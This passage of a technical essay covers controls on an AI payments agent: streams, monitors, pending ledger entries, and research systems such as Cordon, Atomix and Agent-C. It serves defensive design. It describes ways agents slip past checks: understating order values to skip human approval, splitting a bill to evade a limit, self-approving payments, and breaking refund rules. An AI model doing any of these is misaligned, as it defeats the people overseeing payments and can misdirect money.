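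This order gives complete mediation only if the permissions enforce it. The agent may write only to the proposed topic. Only the monitor, or the program that records a clerk's decision, may write to the approved topic. Only the posting program may hold passwords for the ledger and the payment service. If the old nightly import still has a ledger password, it can write to the ledger without passing the monitor.

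The approved topic also needs to hold a full copy of the payment. If it held only a reference to a record in another database, the agent could change the amount there after the monitor approved it. Nobody can edit a message in the log, so the posting program acts on exactly what the monitor checked.

Kleppmann and colleagues have a single executor handle each account's requests one at a time. Suppose the company has $50,000 in its account and the agent proposes two payments of $30,000. If two monitors each checked one payment in parallel, both could find enough money and approve. A single executor approves the first payment, subtracts it from the balance, and refuses the second. To handle more traffic, the system gives each account its own log and executor. A request that depends on several logs passes through stages that each check it against one log.

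A crash can make the executor process the same request twice. In Kleppmann and colleagues' design, the executor is deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same result), so it reaches the same decision both times. It may publish a duplicate payment event, but later programs recognise the ID and ignore the copy.

A monitor that uses a language model breaks that assumption. It might approve a payment, crash, and refuse the same payment after restarting. The company should therefore save each verdict under the payment's ID and have the restarted monitor look for a saved verdict before making a new one.

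With this design, every request in the log will eventually get an answer, but Kleppmann and colleagues acknowledge that there is no upper bound on how long that takes. The agent also gets less immediate feedback than it would from a direct call. A successful write to the proposed topic means only that the company has received the request, so the agent must not report the supplier as paid until the posting program confirms the payment.

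### What Kafka's transactions guarantee

For each proposal, the monitor publishes the approved payment, saves its verdict, and records how far it has read in the proposed topic. If it crashes between these writes, the records will be inconsistent. Kafka's transactions solve this by grouping writes to several topics with the update to the reader's position, so that either all of them take effect or none do.

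By default, a Kafka reader also receives messages from transactions that are unfinished or have failed. The posting program therefore needs the "read committed" setting, which lets it receive a transaction's messages only after the transaction has succeeded. Otherwise, the monitor could publish an approval and crash before saving its verdict, and the posting program could pay the supplier even though Kafka cancels the transaction.

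An open Kafka transaction would be the wrong way to hold an agent's payment while a monitor decides whether to commit it. The program that starts a transaction also commits it, so the agent would control its own approval. In Kafka, "committed" means only that a group of messages arrived together, not that the payment is right. A monitor set to "read committed" couldn't read the payment until after the decision. An open transaction also delays every later message in the same partition for readers with that setting, and Kafka cancels it after a time limit, one minute by default.

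Kafka's transactions don't extend to the bank either. Kleppmann and colleagues explain that a guarantee to process each event exactly once doesn't cover external systems, because the stream and the external system would have to commit together, which many systems don't support. If the posting program crashes just after instructing the bank, it may send the instruction again when it restarts. Salas's remedy for repeated requests applies here too, so the payment's ID has to be passed all the way to the payment service.

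### Redpanda's trading demonstration

Akidau and colleagues describe a working example, built by Redpanda, in which three agents manage investments for several clients and communicate only through streams. A Signal Agent researches the markets for each client and publishes its findings to a message channel. A Decision Agent reads those findings, looks up the client's holdings, available cash and recent prices, and recommends a trade with an estimated value and a written reason. An Execution Agent sends orders to a broker and records the results.

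The agents never call each other. Each has its own credentials, which limit the channels it can use, so the Signal Agent can't write an order and the Execution Agent can't approve one. When the Decision Agent requests a portfolio, the gateway fills in the client from the agent's credentials, so the model can't request another client's holdings by mistake.

The Decision Agent sends all its recommendations to a single channel. The infrastructure then compares the estimated value of each recommended order with a threshold. Orders below the threshold go straight to the Execution Agent's channel, while larger ones wait in an approval app for a person. The Decision Agent cannot read the threshold or choose the route, and its output is the same either way.

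In the design that Akidau and colleagues describe, the Decision Agent can't change the threshold for human approval, but it supplies the order value that the system compares with the threshold. A compromised or confused agent could therefore avoid approval by misreporting the value, although Akidau and colleagues claim it can't. Suppose the threshold is $10,000 and the agent recommends 1,000 shares at $42 each but estimates the value at $4,200. The order skips the human reviewer, even though it will cost $42,000. To prevent this, the infrastructure would have to calculate the value itself from the number of shares and an independent price.

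Supplier payments are easier in this respect because the proposal contains the actual amount. If the gate checks the same field that the payment service uses, the agent can't understate the amount without also paying less. This doesn't help if the agent has misread the invoice, so the monitor still needs a copy of it.

The Execution Agent acts after the check and has access to the broker, so by Anderson's rule it is part of the security apparatus. If a language model composes the final order, that order may differ from the approved one. An ordinary program that copies the approved fields would be safer and far easier to test. For the same reason, the posting program in the payments company should not contain a language model.

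The demonstration shows that a company can connect agents, channels and human approval in this order, even when parts of the system run on other companies' services. It comes from a short design paper by the vendor, which does not report error rates, false stops or delays. The paper also assumes that the infrastructure is trustworthy and administrators have written the right policies, so it offers no evidence on how often either assumption fails.

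### Whether streams should prevent or only observe

RisingWave, which sells a database for analysing streams, argues against using streams to block payments. Its *AI Agents Are Handling Payments. Here's What Breaks* divides a payment system into a write layer and a read layer. The write layer moves the money, and its database transaction should reject any payment that breaks a limit. The read layer follows the stream of completed transactions, keeps running totals and raises alerts.

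In RisingWave's example, an agent has $5,000 a month to spend on software. A supplier offers a four-hour discount, and the agent commits $6,200 to annual renewals. The spending figures update in batches, so nobody gets an alert until after the agent has committed the money. A live stream could warn someone at 80% of the budget, but the hard limit would still belong in the transaction that deducts the money.

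RisingWave suggests that the transaction could take the spending total from the stream, which weakens its own case. That total arrives slightly late, so two payments submitted together might both pass against the old figure. The transaction needs to use a total stored in its own database and lock that total while it checks the payment.

Kleppmann and colleagues disagree with RisingWave less than they appear to. Their executor reads a stream and prevents payments, but it keeps its own balance and decides one request at a time, as a ledger's transaction would. RisingWave's warning applies to a monitor that relies on a delayed copy of the balance.

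A check belongs in the ledger's transaction when the ledger has all the facts and can decide in milliseconds. Such checks include whether the account has enough money, whether the accounting period has closed, and whether the company has already paid this invoice number. If two agents submit the same invoice at the same instant, a database rule that allows each invoice number only once will block one of the submissions. This doesn't require a broker or cooperation from the agents' developers.

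A command stream works better when the check needs a person, a slow model or facts from several systems. A database transaction left open while a clerk looks for an invoice could block other work on the same records. Kleppmann and colleagues note that most transactions now last no longer than a single web request, so a review that takes minutes has to happen before the transaction starts.

The stream could be an ordinary database table of pending payments instead of Kafka. Two thousand payments a day is about four a minute over an eight-hour day, which a table could handle easily. Either will work as long as the proposal comes before the verdict, the verdict comes before the posting, and no other program can post.

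The payments company needs both kinds of check because an approval can go out of date. A clerk might approve a $30,000 payment at 10:00, when the account holds $50,000. If another payment takes $25,000 at 10:05, only $25,000 is left when the posting program reaches the approved payment at 10:10. The clerk was right about the invoice, but only the ledger's transaction can check the balance at the moment of posting.

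## Holding a write until it has been checked

A clerk approved an agent's $30,000 payment at 10:00, but another payment used the money before the ledger posted the approved one. The company could have avoided this by reserving the money when the agent proposed the payment. A ledger reserves money with a pending entry, which sets the funds aside without moving them. The entry stays pending until someone posts or cancels it, or until it expires.

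### Pending entries

TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, has built-in support for pending transfers. Its *Two-Phase Transfers* documentation explains that the first step reserves an amount, and the second either posts the transfer, which moves the money, or voids it, which releases the reservation. If neither happens within a set number of seconds, the transfer expires and the full amount returns to the original account. A program can post or void a pending transfer only once, so if one clerk approves a payment while another cancels it, one request succeeds and the other gets an error.

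Hotels hold money on guests' cards in the same way. Castor Labs' *Two-Phase Payments*, a guide to a software library, gives the example of a hotel that pre-authorises a guest's card at booking. The guest can't spend the held money elsewhere, but the hotel doesn't have it yet. The hotel captures (collects) the payment at check-in, or releases the hold if the guest cancels.

Suppose the payments company has $50,000 in cash, and its agent proposes paying $42,000 for the $4,200 furniture invoice. The payment debits accounts payable and credits cash. Rust Digger's *two phase transfers*, a copy of older TigerBeetle documentation, shows separate pending and posted totals for each account. The table below shows how those totals would change in this example, with the last two rows as alternative outcomes.

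| Event | Accounts payable: pending debits | Accounts payable: posted debits | Cash: pending credits | Cash: posted credits | Cash left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| The agent proposes $42,000 | $42,000 | $0 | $42,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| A clerk posts $4,200 | $0 | $4,200 | $0 | $4,200 | $45,800 |
| A clerk cancels, or the hold expires | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |

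The clerk can correct the amount while posting because TigerBeetle accepts any amount up to the one reserved. If the agent had made the opposite mistake and read $42,000 as $4,200, the clerk would have to cancel the entry and start a new payment. TigerBeetle's *August in TigerLand* (2024) explains that in older versions, posting an amount of zero posted the full pending amount. A monitor that tried to reduce a wrong payment to zero in those versions would have posted the full payment instead.

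A hold on a wrong amount can also block correct payments. While the $42,000 is pending, the company has only $8,000 to spend, so a ledger that doesn't allow overdrafts would reject a genuine $30,000 payment. This is one reason to limit how long a hold may last.

The reservation exists only in the company's ledger, so an employee using the bank's website could still spend the money. The posting program should instruct the bank only after the entry has posted. If it instructed the bank first, the reservation might expire before the entry posted, and the money would leave without a matching entry.

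The agent must be able to create a pending entry but not post one, or it could approve its own payments. The company should also keep the agent from choosing the timeout. Rafiki, another payment system, puts a withdrawal through both phases when its timeout is above zero, according to its manual, *Two-phase transfers*. An agent could skip the hold there by setting the timeout to zero. In TigerBeetle, a program marks a transfer as pending separately from setting the timeout, which is optional. Leaving the timeout out keeps the hold but may leave it open indefinitely.

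### When one action is too small a unit

For each invoice, the payments agent may also update its notes and email the supplier to say the money is on its way. If the email goes out before the monitor refuses the payment, the supplier will expect money that isn't coming. Checking each action separately doesn't prevent this, because the email was harmless when the agent sent it.

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a system failure. It reads logs that happen to contain an access key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the engineers on call. Each step is part of the job, but the key may end up in the message. A check on the message alone would have to recognise the key even if the summary had changed its form.

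Chen and colleagues also state this limit formally. Let π(H) be the part of an agent's history H that a check can observe. If the observable parts of a harmful history H and a harmless history H′ are identical, so that π(H) = π(H′), the check can't reliably block the harmful write and allow the harmless one. A more capable model inside the check doesn't help unless the check also receives more of the history.

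### Cordon: holding a whole task

Cordon intercepts tool calls as the agent's program sends them, and groups all the calls for one task into a single transaction. Changes to local files go to a shadow copy. The agent can read its own changes there, but they don't reach the real files. Messages, network requests and other outward actions go into an outbox, which stores each one with its destination, its contents and an ID that prevents duplicate sending.

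While the task runs, Cordon records which results influenced which later steps. If the agent summarises a log that contains a key, Cordon marks the summary as derived from a secret, even if the key no longer appears word for word. Before anything takes effect, Cordon validates the file changes, the outbox and the record of influences together. It then applies the file changes and releases the outbox, or it discards both. If an action needs a person's approval, the outbox holds it until that person approves.

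Chen and colleagues give this condition for committing:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, E is its outward actions, and W and D are its local writes and deletions. Cₜ stands for the constraints at time t, which combine what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do and what the system's policy allows. A task may commit only if it is valid under the current constraints, its outward actions are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo its local changes.

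A held payment should be checked against current constraints. If the company withdraws the agent's authority to pay a supplier while a clerk is reviewing a payment, the payment should fail validation, even though the agent had that authority when it proposed the payment. Cordon's rules also tie each approval to one action, one destination and one period of time, so the agent can't reuse a clerk's approval for the next payment.

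In the payments company, the agent's notes would go to the shadow copy, and the bank instruction and the email would go to the outbox. Cordon's shadow copy covers files but not a separate ledger database, which could instead hold the change as a pending entry. Each invoice should be its own task, because otherwise one doubtful invoice could hold up all of the day's 2,000 payments.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that uses a smaller unit, treating each cycle of exploring, executing and validating as a transaction. If a cycle fails, the agent discards it and tries again, which stops an early mistake from spreading through a long analysis. Smaller units would suit the payments agent less well, because an email approved in one cycle could go out before a later cycle reached the payment.

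### Cordon's test on 45 risky tasks

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks designed to end in harm, such as leaking a secret, altering a sensitive file or deleting many files at once. Without protection, the harmful action was committed in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before commit, missed 26 and detected five only after commit. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

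In one task, an agent investigating a checkout problem read a setup note and ran a helper command that looked routine. The command also added data to a configuration file for SSH, a system for logging in to computers remotely. This change wasn't visible in the tool call, but Cordon ran the command against the shadow copy and exposed the change before it could reach the real file.

This perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen and colleagues built the tasks themselves around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. They also reproduced only each rival defence's type of check, not the full product. The test supports their argument that some harm is visible only across several steps, but it doesn't show how often agents cause such harm or how much Cordon would miss in tasks designed by someone else.

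The test also gives no false-stop rate. The closest evidence is that agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with Cordon as without it. On a subset of τ-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks, they succeeded 90.0% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which uses command-line tasks, they succeeded every time in both conditions.

The 45 risky tasks took an average of 25.55 seconds without Cordon. When every approval request was granted, the average rose by 22.7% to 31.35 seconds, including the wait for approval. When risky tasks were rejected, the average was 7.5% lower than without Cordon because the rejected tasks ended early. A clerk would need more than the extra six seconds to find and read an invoice, so holds that need a person will take much longer in practice.

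The shadow copy also made it easier to undo a failed task. In 15 trials, Cordon discarded the changes in a median of about four milliseconds, and the work could resume every time. Restoring the real files with Git, a version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences, and the work could not resume in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up let the work resume in 12 of the 15 trials.

Cordon's guarantees cover only effects it can observe, so they may not cover a tool with hidden side effects. The prototype also has about 14,400 lines of handwritten code, far too many to meet Anderson's size requirement. The company should therefore still put its small separate gate after Cordon.

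### Atomix: holding only what cannot be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) runs some actions immediately and holds others until the transaction commits, depending on the class the company has assigned to each tool.

| Class | When the tool runs | What happens if the transaction aborts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Immediately | Atomix runs a compensating action | Reserving a hotel room |
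| Bufferable | At commit | Atomix discards the action | Writing a local file |
| Irreversible | At commit | Atomix discards the action | Sending an email or a bank transfer |

When Atomix holds an action, the agent receives only an acknowledgement that the action is in the queue.

Once all the tool calls have returned or been cancelled, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agent) seals the transaction, which freezes the list of what the agent has read and what it will change. If the agent tries to add another action after that, Atomix aborts the whole transaction. The agent therefore can't get approval for one payment and then add a second.

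A sealed transaction must also wait for earlier work on the same records. Atomix numbers transactions in order and keeps a counter, called a frontier, for each resource, such as a supplier's record. The commit rule is:

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in R(T)

For a transaction T, R(T) is the set of resources it reads or changes, and e(T) is its number. The orchestrator may raise a resource's frontier to n only after every transaction numbered below n that reads or changes the resource has finished.

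Suppose transaction 5 is changing a supplier's bank details and transaction 7 is a payment to that supplier. The payment can't commit until the frontier for the supplier's record reaches 7, which can't happen while transaction 5 is unfinished. If transaction 5 then commits, the payment is still based on the old bank details, so Atomix detects that the record's version number has changed, aborts the payment and retries it with the new details.

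Atomix doesn't check whether those new details are genuine, or whether any other action is right. A monitor can do this through the pre-commit hook, a function written by the company that examines the sealed transaction and can veto it. In a test with 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all 22 without a hook and none with one. The test confirms that a veto works but doesn't measure how well a monitor would recognise an error.

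A slow monitor would create a queue. While a clerk reviews one payment, every later transaction that touches the same resources has to wait. If each payment lists the company's cash account as a resource, a ten-minute review stops all payments for ten minutes. The company could instead list only the invoice and the supplier, and rely on pending entries in the ledger to protect the cash balance. Several payments could then be reviewed at once.

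### How Atomix coped with failures

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents retail tasks from τ-bench and made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicate or unwanted effects. With Atomix, 57% of 30 runs were clean successes, compared with 0% to 7% for six alternatives, including no protection.

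Checkpoint replay, which saves the agent's state and restarts from there after a failure, reached 53%, one run fewer than Atomix and a statistical tie. On web-browsing tasks with the same failure rate, a combination of locks and a rollback log reached 48%, compared with 57% for Atomix. The wide gap on the retail tasks therefore may not hold for other kinds of work.

Atomix differed more clearly from checkpoint replay on irreversible actions. Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 cases in which an agent's email should not have been sent, for instance because an earlier step had failed. Atomix sent none of these emails. Checkpoint replay sent 200, because restarting the work sent the message again, and a method that relied on compensation sent 400. Every method delivered all the emails in a matching set of 500 valid ones.

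Two other methods also sent none of the invalid emails once the researchers had written special code for the email tool, so the protection isn't unique to Atomix. Atomix needed less code per tool, about 17 lines compared with 30 and 50. As with Cordon, the researchers built simplified versions of the rival methods themselves.

### Facts that change after the check

Atomix's version numbers count only changes made through Atomix. If an employee edits a supplier's bank details directly in the database, the number stays the same and Atomix doesn't detect the change. The payments company can fix this by keeping a version number in the database itself. The monitor would record the number when it checked the payment, and the ledger's transaction would fail if the number had since changed.

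In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) tested this kind of safeguard by varying only the interface between the agent and its tools, keeping the task, model and fault the same. In some tests, a record or the agent's permission changed after the agent had read it. Interfaces with stronger safeguards, such as writes that depend on a version number, reduced unsafe commits by 50 percentage points.

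Wang introduced these faults deliberately, so the figure doesn't show how often they occur in normal use. A version check also can't cover the time between the ledger posting and the bank accepting the payment instruction. If the supplier reports a fraud during those seconds, the company can only try to cancel the payment.

### A retry that pays twice

An agent that gets no reply from the payment service cannot tell whether its instruction never arrived or the reply was lost. Wang points out that no amount of reasoning can therefore guarantee that it chooses correctly between retrying and stopping.

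Salas recommends giving each intended effect an ID, usually called an idempotency key. The payment service recognises a key it has already handled, so retrying is safe whether or not the first instruction arrived. In Wang's tests with three current models, interfaces with this kind of protection reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points.

If the agent generates a new key for each attempt, the service treats a retry as a new payment. Making the key from the supplier and invoice number would prevent this, with an instalment number added if the company pays in parts. The service should also refuse a repeated key with a different amount, because something has changed since the first attempt.

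If a service doesn't support such keys, the company can check what happened to the first payment before trying again. Commonwealth Bank's *timeout processes* describe a more cautious version, in which the bank's system looks up the original transaction after a timeout and, if it went through, sends a request to void it. The system repeats this until it confirms that the payment was declined or voided, until the settlement date passes, or until it runs out of attempts. A payment whose outcome was uncertain is therefore likely to end up declined or voided. For a supplier's bill, which the company still has to pay, retrying with the same key is usually better.

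Preventing duplicates can leave some actions undone. Mohammadi and colleagues crashed Atomix at four points, 50 times each, and found no duplicates. But in the 100 trials where the crash came before the action ran, the action never happened. A missing payment is usually easier to fix than a duplicate one, as long as someone compares the approved payments with the bank statement.

A transaction with two irreversible actions can also fail halfway. Atomix releases the actions one after the other, and if the second keeps failing, Atomix can't undo the first. No program in the company's own systems can prevent this unless both outside services support a shared commit. If an agent has to pay a supplier and send an email saying the money is on its way, it should therefore pay first, because a missing email does less harm than an email about a payment that was never made.

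### A tool in the wrong class

The company could easily classify bank transfers as reversible because its payment software has a refund button. Atomix would then send the money immediately and rely on the refund if the transaction aborted. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails.

Atomix also has an optional class for services that support idempotency keys, and gives payment services as the example. Tools in this class run immediately, like reversible ones, and need no compensating action. Supplier payments don't belong in this class because an idempotency key only prevents duplicates, so the first $42,000 payment would still go through.

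Listing the wrong resources for a tool can also cause errors. In a separate test, lists that were too short led to conflicting changes in 66 of 200 runs. Lists that were too long caused none, although they make transactions wait unnecessarily. The company should therefore list more resources when in doubt.

Even an action correctly classified as reversible can have effects before Atomix undoes it. A pending entry is therefore safer than a reversible one for postings that trigger payments.

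### Compensation and its limits

Once an action has committed, the company can only compensate for it. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a systematic way to do this, called a saga. A saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones, each paired with an operation that can undo it (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026). If a later step fails, the system runs those operations for the steps that have already committed.

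Sagas are harder to use with agents because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a developer can't plan every recovery in advance. RAC instead logs each tool call as it happens. When a call fails, RAC retries it and then looks for an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC works backward through the log and compensates for each completed action. Cancelling a flight, for example, requires the confirmation number from the booking, which RAC finds in the log.

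Developers can specify which tool undoes which, or RAC can use a language model to work it out. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with the more advanced GPT-5.4. These are too few runs to compare the models, but the failures show that even a simple rollback can go wrong.

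A system can also compensate far more often than it needs to. Perera and colleagues gave SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans its recovery with a language model, a scheduling task that had no solution. With the usual limits removed, it made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. The researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original might have behaved differently. Refunds and reversing entries are also writes, so they should pass through the same gate as payments, with their own idempotency keys.

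Compensation also starts only when something detects a problem. The $42,000 payment would go through without any technical error, so RAC would not undo it unless a separate check flagged the amount. Once triggered, RAC undoes the whole task, even if only one step was wrong.

RAC assumes that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find a way to undo what the tool does, and this is its most dangerous limit for payments. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification. They chose it because many harmless actions, such as printing text, have no opposite, and stopping for each one would interrupt normal work. If the payments agent's bank offered no way to cancel a transfer, RAC would skip the transfer during a rollback and could report success even though the money was gone.

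Atomix labels such cases as unresolved so that someone can follow them up. When Mohammadi and colleagues turned the labels off in a test with failing compensations, 36 of 600 transactions wrongly appeared clean. With the labels on, none did. For the payments agent, reversing RAC's assumption is safer. If a tool can change something outside the agent and the company has no tested way to undo the change, every use of that tool should wait for a verdict.

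## Detecting a wrong action from the event stream

A hold only gives the monitor time to determine whether a payment is wrong. The monitor can examine the payment in isolation, compare it with earlier events, or use a language model to assess whether the payment makes sense. Fixed rules can cover single payments and running totals, and they give the same answer every time. A language model can check for errors that nobody knows how to define in a rule, but its answers are much less reliable.

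### Checks on a single payment

The simplest rules need only the proposed payment and a few stored records.

| Check | What the monitor compares | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount limit | The amount with a fixed maximum | $42,000 when the limit is $10,000 | $4,200 for a $420 invoice |
| Known supplier | The bank account with the approved list | A payment to an account nobody approved | A payment to an account that a fraudster got approved last week |
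| Balanced entry | Total debits with total credits | An entry with one half missing | A wrong amount in both halves |
| Matching invoice | The amount, supplier and invoice number with the invoice and purchase order | $42,000 for a $4,200 invoice | An invoice for goods that never arrived |

Matching the invoice is the most useful of these checks, but only if the monitor gets its figures independently of the agent. If the agent misreads the invoice amount as $42,000 and the monitor relies on that reading, the two amounts will agree and the payment will pass. The monitor should take the amount from the purchase order or have a separate program read the original invoice. It should also compare currencies, because 10,000 yen is worth far less than 10,000 dollars.

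### When blocking a bad write helps the agent finish

A gate that refuses a bad write may leave the agent unable to finish its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied when blocking raises the share of tasks an agent completes. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In these tasks, one language model plays a customer and another handles the customer's request by changing a database. The benchmark then checks whether the final state of the database is correct.

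The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures the researchers observed, the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. To catch these failures, they wrote short functions that each take the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and return "allow" or "reject". None of the functions calls a language model. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

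With four such gates, an agent running the budget model GPT-4o mini completed 42.0% of its runs, up from 29.6%, on 50 tasks run five times each. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded all five times rose from 8% to 26%, which matters more to a company that gets only one attempt at each payment.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by five percentage points, which could be chance.

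Reddy and colleagues also compared each block with the benchmark's reference solution, both for the four gates and for a fifth that they had left out of the main test.

| Rule the gate applies | Blocks | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Charge correctly for baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Follow the basic-economy fare rules | 18 | 15 | 3 |
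| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In one task, the customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without them, because the gate checked the database instead of relying on the customer's claims.

Removing any of the other gates from the set of five raised the success rate, even the passenger gate, which was never wrong. A correct block doesn't help if the agent can't find a permitted alternative. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times.

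The gates didn't improve success in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, although a bug in one gate also blocked some corrected requests. With the stronger model GPT-5.2, the airline gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. That result is less certain because the researchers didn't repeat it, and the gates made three tasks worse.

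The researchers wrote the gates for the same tasks they tested them on, so new tasks might show a smaller gain. Some of the improvement may come from the explanation the agent receives. The researchers did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would work as well as the gates.

The results suggest that the payments company should put new rules where its existing software is permissive. A payment service that pays any well-formed instruction resembles the airline's tools, so a gate there should help. If the ledger already rejects unbalanced entries, a second balance check adds little. The company should also test each rule separately, because the airline's gates looked successful as a set even though 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were wrong.

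### Windows, event time and late events

Some errors are visible only across several events. A rule about a sequence needs a window, the set of events it counts together. The window can be a calendar day or a rolling 24 hours. With a calendar-day limit of $10,000, an agent could pay a supplier $9,000 just before midnight and another $9,000 just after. A rolling window would catch the second payment.

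The monitor also has to use either event time, which is when something happened, or processing time, which is when the monitor reads the event. Suppose somebody changes a supplier's bank details at 10:00, but a network fault delays the event until 10:05. If the agent proposes a payment to that supplier at 10:02, the monitor will find no recent change and approve the payment.

Stream-processing programs usually wait for late events. They keep a watermark, an estimate of the time up to which all events have arrived, and close a window once the watermark passes the window's end. A longer wait catches more late events but delays every result. If an event arrives after the window has closed, the program can discard it or issue a corrected result. A later correction is fine for the total in a daily report, but it doesn't reverse a payment that has already been sent. The monitor should therefore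 look up the supplier's current record in the database before it approves a payment, and use the stream for history.

Confluent's *Build Compliant AI Agents With Stateful Stream Processing*, a guide from a company that sells streaming software, describes a similar division. Event-time windows detect gradual changes and runaway loops, and separate policy gates apply fixed rules to the stored state immediately before an action.

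Software that detects bad sequences may have no way to stop them. AgentGuard, a monitoring product for coding agents, converts events from different agents into one format and runs database queries on them as they arrive. According to Timeplus' *Introducing AgentGuard*, earlier versions could block risky tool calls or hold them for approval, but the current version dropped both features. A company that upgraded would still get the warnings but would need another way to block or hold the calls.

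### Four payments that each pass

Suppose the payments company also buys from a printer in Leeds. The company limits each payment to £5,000 and each supplier's daily total to £10,000. The printer sends a genuine invoice for £12,000. The agent tries to pay it, and the gate refuses, giving the £5,000 limit as the reason. The agent then splits the bill into four payments of £3,000, which is a reasonable response to that reason.

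Each payment is within the £5,000 limit, but the fourth would bring the day's total to £12,000. Whether the monitor stops the fourth payment depends on how up to date its total is. In the table below, the agent sends one payment per second and the lagging total is 1.5 seconds out of date.

| Payment | Current total before it | Verdict | Lagging total before it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | Pass | £0 | Pass |
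| 2 | £3,000 | Pass | £0 | Pass |
| 3 | £6,000 | Pass | £3,000 | Pass |
| 4 | £9,000 | Stop | £6,000 | Pass |

A faster stream makes this failure rarer but can't rule it out. If the agent sends all four payments at once, four copies of the monitor could each read a total of £0 and approve.

The company can prevent this by reserving part of the daily allowance as it checks each payment. The database keeps one record per supplier per day and carries out this rule as a single, indivisible step:

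if reserved + amount ≤ £10,000, add the amount to reserved; otherwise refuse

While one request uses the record, the others wait. Three payments succeed, whatever order they arrive in, and the fourth fails because only £1,000 is left. Each hold works like a pending entry, except that it sets aside permission to spend instead of cash. If a clerk cancels a payment or its hold expires, the database must return the £3,000 to the allowance exactly once.

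The gate should take the date from its own clock, so the agent can't charge a payment to yesterday's allowance. It should also count payments by bank account as well as by supplier name, because a duplicate supplier record would otherwise give the same supplier a second £10,000 allowance.

The fourth payment in this example isn't an error, since the company owes the printer £12,000. The company would have done better to hold the original request for a clerk. Instead, the gate refused it and returned the limit as the reason, and the agent learned from this how to get around the limit.

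### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules require one action to come before another. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce such rules. For the payments agent, a developer could require that someone verify a bank account before the agent pays into it:

pay(a) at time t ⇒ verify(a) at some time t′ < t

Agent-C keeps a record of the agent's earlier tool calls and their results. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and passes the record and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If no continuation could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call before it runs and has the model generate another. It can discard just the faulty part of a call when the model's inner workings are accessible, but with commercial models it has to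 start again from the prompt.

Rules can also refer to stored data. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid for by card. The agent's instructions forbade this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund anyway. Agent-C compared the requested account with the one on the order and blocked it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. A task counted as completed only if the agent also broke no rules.

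| Model and tasks | Followed the rules, without Agent-C | Completed, without Agent-C | Completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, every run followed the rules. In 17 further retail tasks with a hostile customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the attacker wanted 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

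The perfect scores show only that the software enforced the rules it had, which may have been incomplete. Blocking did little for agents that failed for other reasons, and more than half of the airline tasks still failed. With an open model, Qwen3-32B, Agent-C completed 35.8% of airline tasks, slightly fewer than the 38.7% completed with AgentSpec, a simpler rule system. Agent-C also took 44% longer than an unguarded agent, averaging 480 seconds per task.

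Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data while it checks a call, so the payments company would still need to reserve the daily allowance atomically if it ran several agents. In the tests, customers' approvals were recorded through a tool that the agent could call, so an agent could apparently satisfy the approval rule by calling the tool without asking the customer. In the payments company, the clerk's own approval software should create the approval event.

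Similar rules can require an agent to gather evidence before it acts. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ECLoop, which holds a coding agent's edit until the event record shows that the agent has inspected the relevant code. A language model proposes what evidence each task needs, and fixed rules check the record for it. On the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ECLoop raised the success rate by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points across two models and two agent programs.

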